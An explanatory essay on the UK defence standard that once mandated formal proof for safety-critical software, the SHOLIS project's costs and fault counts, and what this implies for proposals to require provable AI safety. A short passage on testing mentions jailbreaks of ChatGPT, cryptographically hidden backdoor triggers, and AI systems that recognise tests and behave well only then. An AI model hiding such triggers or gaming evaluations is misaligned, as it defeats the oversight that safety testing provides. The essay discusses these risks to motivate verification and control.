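# What the UK defence formal methods mandate implies for requiring provable AI safety

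## The defence standard that required proof

Def Stan 00-55 was a UK Ministry of Defence standard for military software whose failure could kill people. Its 1991 and 1997 issues required suppliers to use formal methods, which Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, describe as mathematically precise notations for specifying systems and reasoning about them. A supplier had to state in such a notation what the software was to do, and then prove that the code did it. The Ministry dropped this requirement in December 2004. Def Stan 00-56, which took over, asked for a reasoned argument that the system was safe and let the supplier choose the methods.

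Some researchers want advanced AI systems to carry mathematical guarantees of safety, and a legislature could require such guarantees before a system is deployed. The Ministry kept a similar rule for more than thirteen years, on much simpler systems. Its experience is evidence about whether the methods were ready, how much of what mattered could be proved, whether suppliers and inspectors could learn the skills, and whether a rule should specify a method.

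### What it means to prove a program correct

Take a warship with an alarm that must sound exactly when the measured wind exceeds a limit. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, and for this alarm it takes one line:

`alarm ⇔ wind > limit`

Here `alarm` is true when the alarm sounds, and ⇔ means "if and only if". Both directions are needed, because an alarm that never stops would satisfy "if the wind exceeds the limit, the alarm sounds".

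Program specifications usually have two parts. The precondition is what the programmer may assume when the program starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. For the alarm, suppose the precondition is that `wind` and `limit` are whole numbers of knots from 0 to 150, and the postcondition is the line above. This division determines who is responsible for what. If a broken sensor sends the value 999, the precondition is false, so the programmer is not responsible for the result, and the designers of some other part of the system have to deal with the fault.

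The program is as short as its specification:

`if wind > limit then alarm := true else alarm := false`

To connect the two, programmers can use a logic that the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969, in a paper that Jones and Thomas call a "foundation stone" of much of the field. Its rule for assignments works backwards. To find out what must hold before the step `alarm := true`, take the postcondition and write `true` wherever `alarm` stands. The program reaches that step only when the precondition holds and the wind is above the limit, so the first branch yields this statement:

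`0 ≤ wind ≤ 150 and 0 ≤ limit ≤ 150 and wind > limit ⇒ (true ⇔ wind > limit)`

This is a verification condition, a logical statement that a person or a tool derives from a program and its specification. It is a claim about numbers, with no program instructions left in it. It is easy to prove, because the left side assumes `wind > limit`, which makes both sides of the equivalence true. The other branch gives a second condition, which has `false` in place of `true` and assumes `wind ≤ limit`, and is just as easy to prove. Once every verification condition has a proof, the program meets its specification.

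The result covers all 22,801 permitted pairs of values. A tester could run that many cases, but ten such readings instead of two would give about 6 × 10²¹ combinations, too many to run. A proof works on the symbols, so it never has to list the cases. Now suppose the programmer had typed `≥` instead of `>`. The first condition would then require proving `true ⇔ wind > limit` from `wind ≥ limit` alone, which fails when both values are 35. A tester who set the limit to 35 and tried winds of 20, 34, 36 and 50 knots would have missed the error, but anyone attempting the proof would get stuck on the untested case where the wind equals the limit.

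The range in the precondition starts to matter once the program does arithmetic. Suppose the sensor delivers a raw count from 0 to 75, the program doubles it to get knots, and the memory cell can hold values only up to 255. A further verification condition, `0 ≤ count ≤ 75 ⇒ 2 × count ≤ 255`, shows that the doubling can never overflow. Without the precondition, a count of 200 would be a counterexample.

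A proof of this basic kind shows what holds if the program finishes. Showing that it does finish requires a separate argument. The proof also treats `wind` only as a number in the computer's memory, and does not extend to the instrument on the mast, the horn, or the judgement of whoever chose 35 knots. Even Jones and Thomas, who believe that formal methods are essential for high-quality software, describe the question of whether a specification meets its users' needs as "a huge challenge".

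### What the 1991 issue demanded

The Ministry could ask for such proofs because Britain already had people who knew how to produce them, though not many. Jones and Thomas trace the main strands of this expertise. Researchers at Oxford had developed Z, a specification notation based on set theory, partly through work for IBM. Another notation, VDM, came from IBM's laboratory in Vienna and reached British industry through courses and consultancy. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment at Malvern had devised ways of analysing programs, which led to two commercial tool sets. The government's Alvey programme, which ran from 1983 to 1987 with £350 million (at 1982 prices) for information technology as a whole, also paid for work on formal methods. Software to support proof existed too, though it was new. Altran Praxis, in the manual of its *SPADE Proof Checker*, dates the first parts of that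 tool to 1983–84.

The Ministry of Defence published the first issue of the standard as *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991). It had clauses on hazard analysis, the safety plan and the quality of staff, then on specification, design, coding, "formal arguments", dynamic testing and validation. An annex contained a certificate for the finished software. In *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, Chapman, whose firm Praxis was a supplier, summarises the requirements as formalised safety management, a formal specification, formal proof of both the specification and the code, static analysis, and fully independent checking. Praxis built SHOLIS, a shipboard system that advises on helicopter operations, which was the first project to attempt all of the standard's requirements.

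For the wind alarm, the work would have gone roughly as follows. The supplier writes the specification in a notation such as Z and proves things about it before any code exists, for instance that no combination of settings leaves the alarm silent above the limit. The supplier then writes the design, also in formal notation. If the designers decide to store speeds in tenths of a knot, they must show that the design still does what the specification asks, which is easy here because comparing 10 × `wind` with 10 × `limit` always gives the same result as comparing `wind` with `limit`. A further argument, which uses the verification conditions, has to link the design to the code. The aim is an unbroken chain from the statement of what the alarm must do to the program that does it. A mistake in any link would make the alarm wrong even though the proofs on either side of that link still held.

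Static analysis means examining the text of a program without running it. An analysis of information flow could show that the alarm depends only on `wind` and `limit`, and not, for example, on the brightness setting of the display. Other analyses covered timing and memory use, which the one-line specification does not mention. The supplier had to test the program as well as provide proofs, and the standard had a separate clause on testing. To keep the designers from assessing their own work, the standard provided for a separate verification and validation team and an independent safety auditor.

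The standard applied to software that the Ministry of Defence had designated safety-critical. It dealt only with how that software was developed, and the Ministry stated that it "does not deal with the safety of the whole system". It also applied to the tools that a supplier used to develop, test, certify and maintain the software, if hazard analysis showed those tools to be safety-critical. The Ministry could apply all or part of the standard to less critical software too.

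The companion standard, Def Stan 00-56, set out how to decide what counted as safety-critical. Geary (1991), writing from the Ministry's Sea Systems Controllerate, described its background in *Safety Management*. He started from the premise that software can cause harm only as part of a system, so an analyst has to study the system in its surroundings before saying which components need the strictest treatment. The first use of 00-56 was to identify when 00-55 should apply, and Geary expected this to save money by sparing projects that did not need it. He also noted that engineers usually make civilian systems safe by having them stop or hand over to a human when something goes wrong, but that this can be dangerous in military systems. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles can endanger people by firing, but if it shuts itself down during an attack, the whole ship may be lost.

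### The dispute over the draft

*The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces the two standards to the Ministry of Defence in the early 1980s. Geary's account starts later, with a 1986 report in which ACARD, the government's advisory council on applied research, expressed public concern about safety-critical software.

Hansard (1989), the record of parliamentary debates, records that a Member of Parliament asked on 11 April whether the standard would make formal methods mandatory. The defence minister Tim Sainsbury replied that the draft had not yet gone out and that the consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory. In Hansard for 28 April, he explained why the Ministry had not waited for the civilian standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission was preparing. He said that no adequate standard existed for defence equipment and that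 the Ministry had begun its work first. Officials were consulting the British members of the Commission's working group to make the two standards as similar as possible. He left it to the consultation to decide whether firms would have to meet both.

The draft appeared in May 1989 and required both formal specification and formal verification. Jones and Thomas report that several defence companies tried to persuade the Ministry to withdraw it. The Ministry kept the draft, and in October it was still consulting on both drafts and aiming to align them with the civilian work, according to Hansard (*safety critical software*). The title page of the interim standard's successor, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), gives the interim standard's date as 5 April 1991.

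Tierney describes the standards, especially 00-55, as a forum for the "fears and aspirations" of Britain's safety-critical software engineers, whose main dispute was over the compulsory use of formal methods. In Geary's account, the Ministry argued that software is complex and extremely sensitive to small errors. Technology was changing too fast for engineers to learn safety rules from accidents, and in many modern weapons no human could react quickly enough to take over from a faulty computer. Flaws found after production typically cost a hundred times as much to correct as those that designers caught early. The suppliers argued that they could not deliver what the Ministry wanted. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalls a series of industry representatives telling the launch meeting in Malvern that the standard was unworkable and "shouldn't even be tried". Chapman records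 the two usual reasons for that view, which were still common when Praxis built SHOLIS in 1996 and 1997. Critics said that proof was too difficult for anyone without a doctorate in mathematics and that there were no effective tools for it. Testing was another worry, and Ould (1991), in *Testing*, compared what the standard required with what was then possible and used the comparison to challenge the makers of methods and tools. Amey, Chapman and Ould all worked for Praxis, a firm that sold formal development, so most of this account of the suppliers' objections comes from people with an interest in answering them.

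### From interim standard to the present issues

Although the 1991 text had the word "interim" on its cover, Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, told users of the Z notation that it "mandates the use of formal methods" in a large and influential part of British industry. The second issue, dated 1 August 1997, dropped the interim label but kept the requirement.

The second issue replaced "safety critical" software with "safety related" software in its title, and the Ministry of Defence's volume of guidance had a section on software of differing safety integrity levels. These levels grade how much assurance a safety function needs, from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. An annex explained how to tailor the requirements to each level. Escher Technologies, which sells verification software, says the second issue called for formal specification and design, structured design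 methods, static analysis and dynamic testing.

The 1997 guidance also had a chapter on the software safety case and an annex on how to prepare one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the software is safe enough for its use. Suppliers in 1997 therefore worked under a standard that dealt with both proof and argument, and the Ministry later removed the compulsory method.

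Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56 superseded Def Stan 00-55 on 17 December 2004. Issue 3 was interim, and the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) removed the interim label in June 2007. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes the 2007 text as goal-based because it required a structured argument, supported by diverse evidence, that a system was safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment. According to Jolliffe's *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), the Ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. The Ministry no longer required it for new equipment but retained it for maintaining equipment already in service, and Jolliffe reports that it remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards.

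In 2014 the Ministry revived the number 00-55, partly because suppliers still lacked clear guidance on software. *New draft of 00-55 now available* (Parsons, 2014) announced the draft to safety engineers in July, and the final text came out on 12 December. The standard now covered "programmable elements" and did not restore the formal methods mandate. According to Jones and Thomas, it recommended civil standards, including DO-178 for aircraft software and IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety systems, which grew out of the Commission's work.

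Both standards remain in force, now numbered 00-055 and 00-056. The government's Contracts Finder site carries Issue 8 of 00-056 Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), dated 14 October 2023, with a note that Issue 6 of Part 2 is valid alongside it. In the first half of 2026, two standards dealers listed Issue 5 of 00-055, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), as current. In that issue, the Ministry prefers contractors to follow recognised good practice under an established open standard. A contractor who wants to work differently must propose an alternative and justify it.

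## What proposals for provable AI safety ask for

The Ministry of Defence no longer insists on proof, but some AI researchers want mathematical guarantees for systems much harder to describe than an alarm on a warship. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven limit on how likely it is to break a safety rule. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a stricter approach, with computer chips that run only programs that have a proof of safety. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has committed £59 million to related work. These three efforts are not independent, because Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and its lead author, David Dalrymple, launched ARIA's programme.

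### The case against relying on tests

Developers check their most capable AI models before release mainly by testing them, including by red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out how it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such tests find real faults, but object that nobody can tell from a clean result which faults the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safety rules within a day. Someone could even plant a hidden trigger in a model and use cryptography to make it practically impossible for testers to find.

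Testing can at least give an estimate of a system's failure rate. The 2024 paper suggests that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that the rate was below one per million miles would need about three million miles without a failure. The estimate also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would make the earlier mileage a poor guide.

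That assumption is harder to defend for advanced AI, because attackers look for inputs that testers did not try, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that high confidence requires a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, so that engineers can reason about untested cases. They draw a comparison with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, since engineers got those results without formally proving bridges safe.

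Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. They rely on the fact that a computer has a finite number of states and on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They are right that a property with no proof can be violated, because checking every state of a finite machine would itself be a proof. But a developer hardly ever knows that no proof exists, only that nobody has found one, which can also be true of a safe system if its shortest proof is extremely long.

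Dalrymple and colleagues recommend keeping testing as part of a portfolio. Developers would use evaluations that need few resources now and add stronger guarantees as researchers work out how to produce them.

### A bound on the probability of harm

A guaranteed safe AI system, as the 2024 paper defines it, depends on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI system against both and produces a certificate that other people can audit. In its simplest form the guarantee is a bound:

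`P(π violates S) ≤ ε, for every P that W allows`

π is the system's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has observed so far. S is the safety specification and W is the world model. Each P is a probability distribution over what might happen, and W may allow many of them. ε is the highest probability of violating S that the certificate permits.

Suppose an AI system decides each evening which electric cars in a district may charge, and the local transformer can carry 500 kilowatts. S is the requirement that the total load never exceed 500 kilowatts. Under W, a charging car draws 7 kilowatts, and the district's other demand exceeds 300 kilowatts on at most one evening in 10,000. If the verifier can show that the system never lets more than 28 cars charge at once, the cars draw at most 196 kilowatts. The load can then exceed 500 kilowatts only when other demand exceeds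 300, so ε is 1/10,000 per evening. Under the same assumptions, the probability of exceeding 500 kilowatts at least once in a year is at most 3.65%.

W gives no probabilities for when drivers plug in their cars, so the guarantee has to hold for every pattern of plugging in. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general this way, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. The modeller lists what people might do, and the verifier has to show that the guarantee holds for every possibility listed.

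The paper's appendix gives a more general version, in which the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible set. In the bound above, the number is the probability of a violation and the permissible set runs from 0 to ε. Ideally, according to the paper, society would set such limits through collective deliberation.

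The specification for the ship's alarm related a program's output to its inputs, so its proof needed no world model. A specification about power cuts relates outputs to outcomes, so its proof needs a model of how chargers affect a transformer. In this respect the proposal requires more than Def Stan 00-55, which covered only the software.

The bound depends on how accurate the world model W is, and a footnote in the paper shows how quickly errors in W can add up. Suppose W is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. If a policy provably satisfies its specification in the model for n steps, it satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With one step per second and δ at one in a million, the guaranteed probability is still 99% after 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), but only 37% after a million seconds (about eleven and a half days). This is one reason to certify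 a system for a limited period, as the paper suggests, and to shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
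| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against human-made ones | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models after a full audit by human experts | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | Test templates with randomised content |
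| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic in which neural networks tie some human concepts to physical states | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Formal parts that an AI writes and humans audit | The same attacks, guided also by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
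| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The level 6 search, aimed first at the likeliest faults |
| 8 | | | Level 7 with a known measure of coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9 with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The car-charging argument reaches level 9, with a world model and a specification both at about level 3. The top level for world models uses no model at all, which is possible for a rule such as "no schedule contains more than 28 cars". Anyone can check that rule without knowing anything about the district, but checking "the transformer never overloads" requires such knowledge. One system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and looser ones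 of the people around it.

The paper's examples vary widely in difficulty. One is translating a program from C into Rust, where the specification is that both versions do the same thing and the Rust version lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The world model in that case needs little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is stabilising the climate, which would need a model of how the climate would respond to large-scale intervention.

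### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into the hardware. They build on an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. Their proposed chip would check the proof against the specifications in force and run the program only if the proof is valid.

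To get such programs, AI developers would first train neural networks, as they do now, to discover useful algorithms. People, with help from AI, would write the specification. AI would then write ordinary software that does the same job as the network, along with the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed software will generally not be a neural network, because a language model's inner workings look too messy to verify. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, will provide tools to turn what a network has learned into readable code.

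The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a complete checker for Metamath, one system of formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof, provided that it has no influence over the checker.

The same idea extends to physical devices. In the paper's bioterrorism example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and sends drones to spread it. The design software, the data-centre chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety. These protections would apply first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Another kind of secure hardware would enforce the procedure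 for changing the rules, such as a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge some of the gaps in their plan. In 2023, no AI could verify code well enough to carry it out. They also worry that only an AI with human-level generality may be able to turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that by then it would be too late. They suggest starting with requirements like "nobody can log in without valid credentials", because these are far easier to formalise than "don't drive humanity extinct".

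### What ARIA set out to build, and what it is building

ARIA's programme began in mid-2024 with an aim close to the 2024 paper's. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* notice for the first funding round describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system meant to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper would combine scientific world models with proofs, and provide guarantees like those expected in nuclear power and passenger aviation.

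The plan had three parts. The first, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of April 2025, was a language and platform for maintaining world models and specifications and for checking proof certificates. The second was machine learning, and ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit body for it. The third was a set of applications, with nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team wanted AI to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid, a much larger version of the charging problem above. The university said grid operators had not adopted such systems because the systems lacked safety guarantees.

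ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he probably would not have picked any team. ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of applications in physical systems, though it let existing projects run to their scheduled end. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than an open-ended chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA says has proved false.

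The politics had also changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis she wrote as director in May 2026, Ammann says the original plan was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. She thinks a timely international consensus has become less likely. The programme has moved the £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

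Its first applications are in cybersecurity. In September 2026 ARIA opened a call for security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks their work. ARIA says that by early December it was backing eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

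Most of the near-term work now uses AI to prove properties of conventional software, though ARIA still hopes to reach power grids, supply chains and clinical trials, and Ammann still wants to be able to write specifications that cap the probability of a harmful outcome. ARIA attributes the change of plan to the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement, and does not say that the gatekeeper failed technically. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work, and better evidence about how hard it would be to get one adopted.

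### What gets proved, and who has to accept it

"Provable safety" could refer to at least four different things, and the charging system can illustrate all of them.

A supplier might prove a property of the neural network itself. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so a proof can in principle cover all its inputs, as the proof for the alarm covered every permitted pair of readings. For the charging system, the theorem would be that no combination of inputs makes the network switch on more than 28 chargers. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a large literature on such proofs, which are usually about a network's inputs and outputs. An assessor would have to accept that the theorem is worth having and know that the network in service is the one in the proof, because further training changes the function and the theorem may no longer hold.

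The supplier could instead leave the network alone and use a gatekeeper to check each of its outputs. A small program counts the cars in every schedule and rejects any schedule with more than 28. The network can be inscrutable or even hostile, since no schedule takes effect until it passes the check. The proof covers a single schedule, which a machine accepts or rejects on the spot. People decide earlier, when they approve the checker and its rule. They also need a plan for what happens after a rejection. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, and they call for a trustworthy backup. Geary raised the same difficulty about naval guns in 1991.

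The counting program, the operating system beneath it and the encryption that protects its messages are all conventional software. The third possibility is to prove such software correct, which is the closest to what Def Stan 00-55 required. In November 2026 a team at Google DeepMind published a proof of this kind for the encryption in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote millions of lines of proof about the compiled program, the version that a processor runs, and flagged 1% of the code for people to review. The proof has to convince whoever relies on the software. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* quotes Signal's chief technology officer as saying that the work gave the company greater confidence in its code's privacy guarantees.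 A proof like this could show that an AI agent cannot break out of its container, but not whether the agent gives good advice.

Finally, a supplier might have to bound the harm the system does in the real world, as in the formula with ε. The proof then covers the AI system, the equipment around it and the model of its surroundings. Many more people have a say in whether to accept it. Electrical engineers have to agree that other demand passes 300 kilowatts on at most one evening in 10,000, and the regulator and the residents have to decide whether that risk of a power cut is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the developer has to write down every assumption and outsiders can challenge it. Ammann adds that a regulator who did not help produce a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question, and may have to check it without seeing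 the supplier's secrets.

### From research proposal to legal requirement

Most of this is a research agenda. Dalrymple and colleagues do say that developers should have to demonstrate safety guarantees above some threshold of risk or capability, but they don't specify the threshold. They say only that stronger guarantees will become increasingly critical once AI systems substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy. They also think proof certificates could be useful in treaties, because rival states can check them without trusting each other. They argue that a similar ability to verify helped several nuclear treaties succeed.

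Tegmark and Omohundro do propose a legal duty, though only in outline. Providers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that it runs only code proven to comply with safety standards agreed on by society. They compare this with medicines, which a company may sell only after satisfying experts at a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison holds for the burden of proof, which falls on the seller in both cases. It holds less well for the evidence, because the FDA's experts judge clinical trial results, whereas the hardware would accept only a formal proof. An official who thought a product safe enough on balance could not make an exception unless the rules built into the hardware allowed it.

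Anyone drafting such a law would have to specify which of the four objects the supplier's proof must cover. If the law required proof only about the conventional software, the charging company could comply by verifying its counting program. The district could still lose power on an evening when other demand reached 400 kilowatts, even though the company had complied. If the law required a bound on harm, someone with public authority would have to set ε and approve the world model.

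Britain's arrangements for testing advanced AI before release are much looser than this. In October 2026 the government's AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A month earlier, the institute had said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. A British law that required proof before deployment would therefore have to legally require developers to give access, as well as replace tests with proofs.

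## What compliance took in practice

When suppliers told the Ministry of Defence that Def Stan 00-55 was unworkable, nobody had yet tried to meet all of its requirements. The best evidence on whether they were right comes from SHOLIS, a shipboard helicopter system that Praxis began in 1993. King, Hammond and colleagues believe it was the first project completed under the standard's 1991 issue. Their paper, *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), records what each stage cost and how many faults it found. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which also sold the programming tools the project used.

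SHOLIS, the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System, stores the conditions in which each type of helicopter may take off, land or carry out other operations, and continually compares them with readings from the ship's sensors. If the wind or the ship's motion exceeds the limits for the chosen operation, alarms sound and warnings appear on displays on the bridge and the flight deck. The one-line wind alarm described earlier is a simplified version of this function. Any software that could cause the loss of an aircraft by giving a wrong answer had to meet safety integrity level 4. Praxis built the rest to roughly level 3.

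### From English to code

Praxis engineers turned more than 4,000 requirements in English into a specification of about 300 pages, written in Z and English with some vector geometry. A design document then added what the specification left open, such as the program's structure, scheduling and memory use. Only one part of the specification needed a more detailed version in Z before coding.

The programmers wrote almost all the code in SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada. SPARK leaves out features that make programs hard to reason about, such as pointers and recursion. It also adds annotations, which an Ada compiler skips as comments but the SPARK tools read. Some annotations list the data that a procedure may use or change. Others give the procedure's precondition and postcondition, or a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. A tool, the Examiner,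 generates the verification conditions by Hoare's backwards method. The Simplifier automatically proves as many of these as it can, and engineers try to prove the rest with the interactive Proof Checker.

The team also wrote about 150 proofs about the specification, which filled some 500 pages. The key safety proofs showed that reading the sensors, making the comparison and producing the output, in that order, gives the correct warning. As with the wind alarm, the team had to prove that the warning appears when it should and only then, because a false alarm could keep a helicopter from landing safely.

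About 70% of the Z proofs dealt with preconditions. They checked that each operation had a possible result in every situation where someone might use it. Suppose pressing a button raises the wind limit by 5 knots, but another part of the specification caps the limit at 150. If the limit is already 148, no result satisfies both requirements, and anyone who attempts the proof will discover the conflict.

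The Z proofs were mostly arguments on paper. Engineers wrote out the main steps, with some help from a tool that expanded definitions, and left out the detailed manipulation of symbols. They then translated the Z into SPARK annotations by hand. King and colleagues concede that this translation could look like a weak point, though they found very few errors in it. Machines checked only that the code matched the annotations.

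To save work, the team proved functional correctness only for the level 4 code. Information flow analysis showed that the other code could not wrongly interfere with critical data. But all the software ran on one processor, so a crash or an endless loop anywhere could silence the alarm. The team therefore gave reasons why every loop would terminate, and proved that no part of the SPARK program could divide by zero, overflow or read outside an array.

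### Effort, machines and people

The finished software had about 133,000 lines: 14,000 were executable Ada statements, 13,000 were declarations, 74,000 were annotations and 32,000 were comments or blank. There were more than five lines of annotation per statement, partly because the programmers spread many annotations over extra lines to make them easier to maintain.

The Examiner generated about 9,000 verification conditions. Some 5,900 concerned errors such as overflow, and the other 3,100 concerned whether the code met its specification. The Simplifier proved 6,800 of the total automatically, including 84% of the overflow group, which implies only about 60% of the others. People proved nearly all of the remaining 2,200 or so with the Proof Checker. They argued informally where a proof would have repeated an earlier one or needed a formal hardware description that nobody had.

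Chapman and Schanda call the experience "painful" in *Are We There Yet?* (2014). The whole company shared one server, and the Simplifier could take hours or days on a single subprogram. On a 2013 computer with newer tools, the entire proof took about 11 minutes and left 440 conditions unproved instead of 2,200. In *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, Chapman (2016) recalled waiting whole weekends for results. Grazebrook (2016), an Airbus engineer, replied that such comparisons do not show how much more software people can produce for the same effort. The objection is fair, because fewer unproved conditions would save engineers a good deal of time, but they would still have to write the specification and the annotations.

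The project took 19 person-years. Proof accounted for about 7% of that, or roughly 16 person-months, while unit testing, which checks small pieces of a program separately, took 25%. The 7% includes the time to write 20,000 lines of proof annotations but not the time to write the formal specification in Z, which Praxis would have produced anyway. A supplier used to specifying software in English would also have had to write a formal specification and train its staff, so complying would have added more work for most suppliers than it did for Praxis.

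Four engineers did the proofs. All were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had used formal methods for several years, though only one had used the Simplifier and the Proof Checker before. King and colleagues concluded that proofs in Z are commercially worthwhile only if the engineers have significant experience of Z and some exposure to proof. They thought newcomers could learn the code-proof tools on the job if they understood programs well and knew ideas such as loop invariants. The work therefore needed people who were scarce, though they did not need the doctorate in mathematics that some critics had said was necessary.

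The two engineers who wrote the Z proofs reviewed each other's work. A separate verification team, also from Praxis, then reviewed the code proofs and a sample of the Z proofs, and found only typographical errors in the sample. The customer inspected none of the proofs. Someone with the SPARK tools could have rerun the code proofs, but checking the Z proofs meant reading up to 500 pages of mathematics.

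### What proof found and what testing found

King and colleagues counted 330 faults, including only errors that could have led to a fault in the delivered system. Mistakes in test scripts, for example, did not count. To compare methods, they divided the number of faults found at each verification stage by the person-days spent on that stage.

*Fault Breakdown*, a summary on a University of Texas website, gives the percentages below. They differ by less than one percentage point from those King, Hammond and colleagues had already published in *The Value of Verification* (1999). The last column shows a stage's share of the faults divided by its share of the effort, only for stages whose main purpose was to find faults.

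| Stage | Faults found | Effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.25% | 5% | |
| Z proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5% | 2% | |
| Detailed design, coding and informal testing | 26.25% | 17% | |
| Unit testing | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration testing | 1.25% | 1% | 1.3 |
| Code proof | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
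| Acceptance testing | 1.25% | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| Other, such as management and training | 8% | 32% | |

If a year has 220 working days, Z proof found about one fault for every two person-days of work, and unit testing found about one for every 20.

Two groups worked on the same specification at the same time, after both the developers and the verification team had formally reviewed it. Engineers who tried to prove properties of the specification found 50 faults, while the verification team found four with a similar amount of effort, spent writing about 300 pages of test cases from it. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because the verification team's main job was to write tests, and running those tests later exposed many more faults. It is still good evidence that attempting a proof makes people read a specification much more closely than a review does.

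The precondition proofs exposed 11 operations with contradictory requirements and seven with missing cases. Engineers working on the proofs also found six operations that were consistent but specified the wrong behaviour. The preconditions of those six were as expected, but an engineer working on each proof noticed that the Z specification did not mean what everyone had assumed. An automatic prover could have completed the same proofs without anyone noticing these errors. That is a reason for caution about plans to have AI write proofs, unless people study the specifications just as closely.

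System validation, which tested the complete system, found about 70 faults, more than any other verification stage. Many of them came from the requirements themselves or from mistakes in expressing the requirements in Z, so proving the code against the Z specification could not have revealed them.

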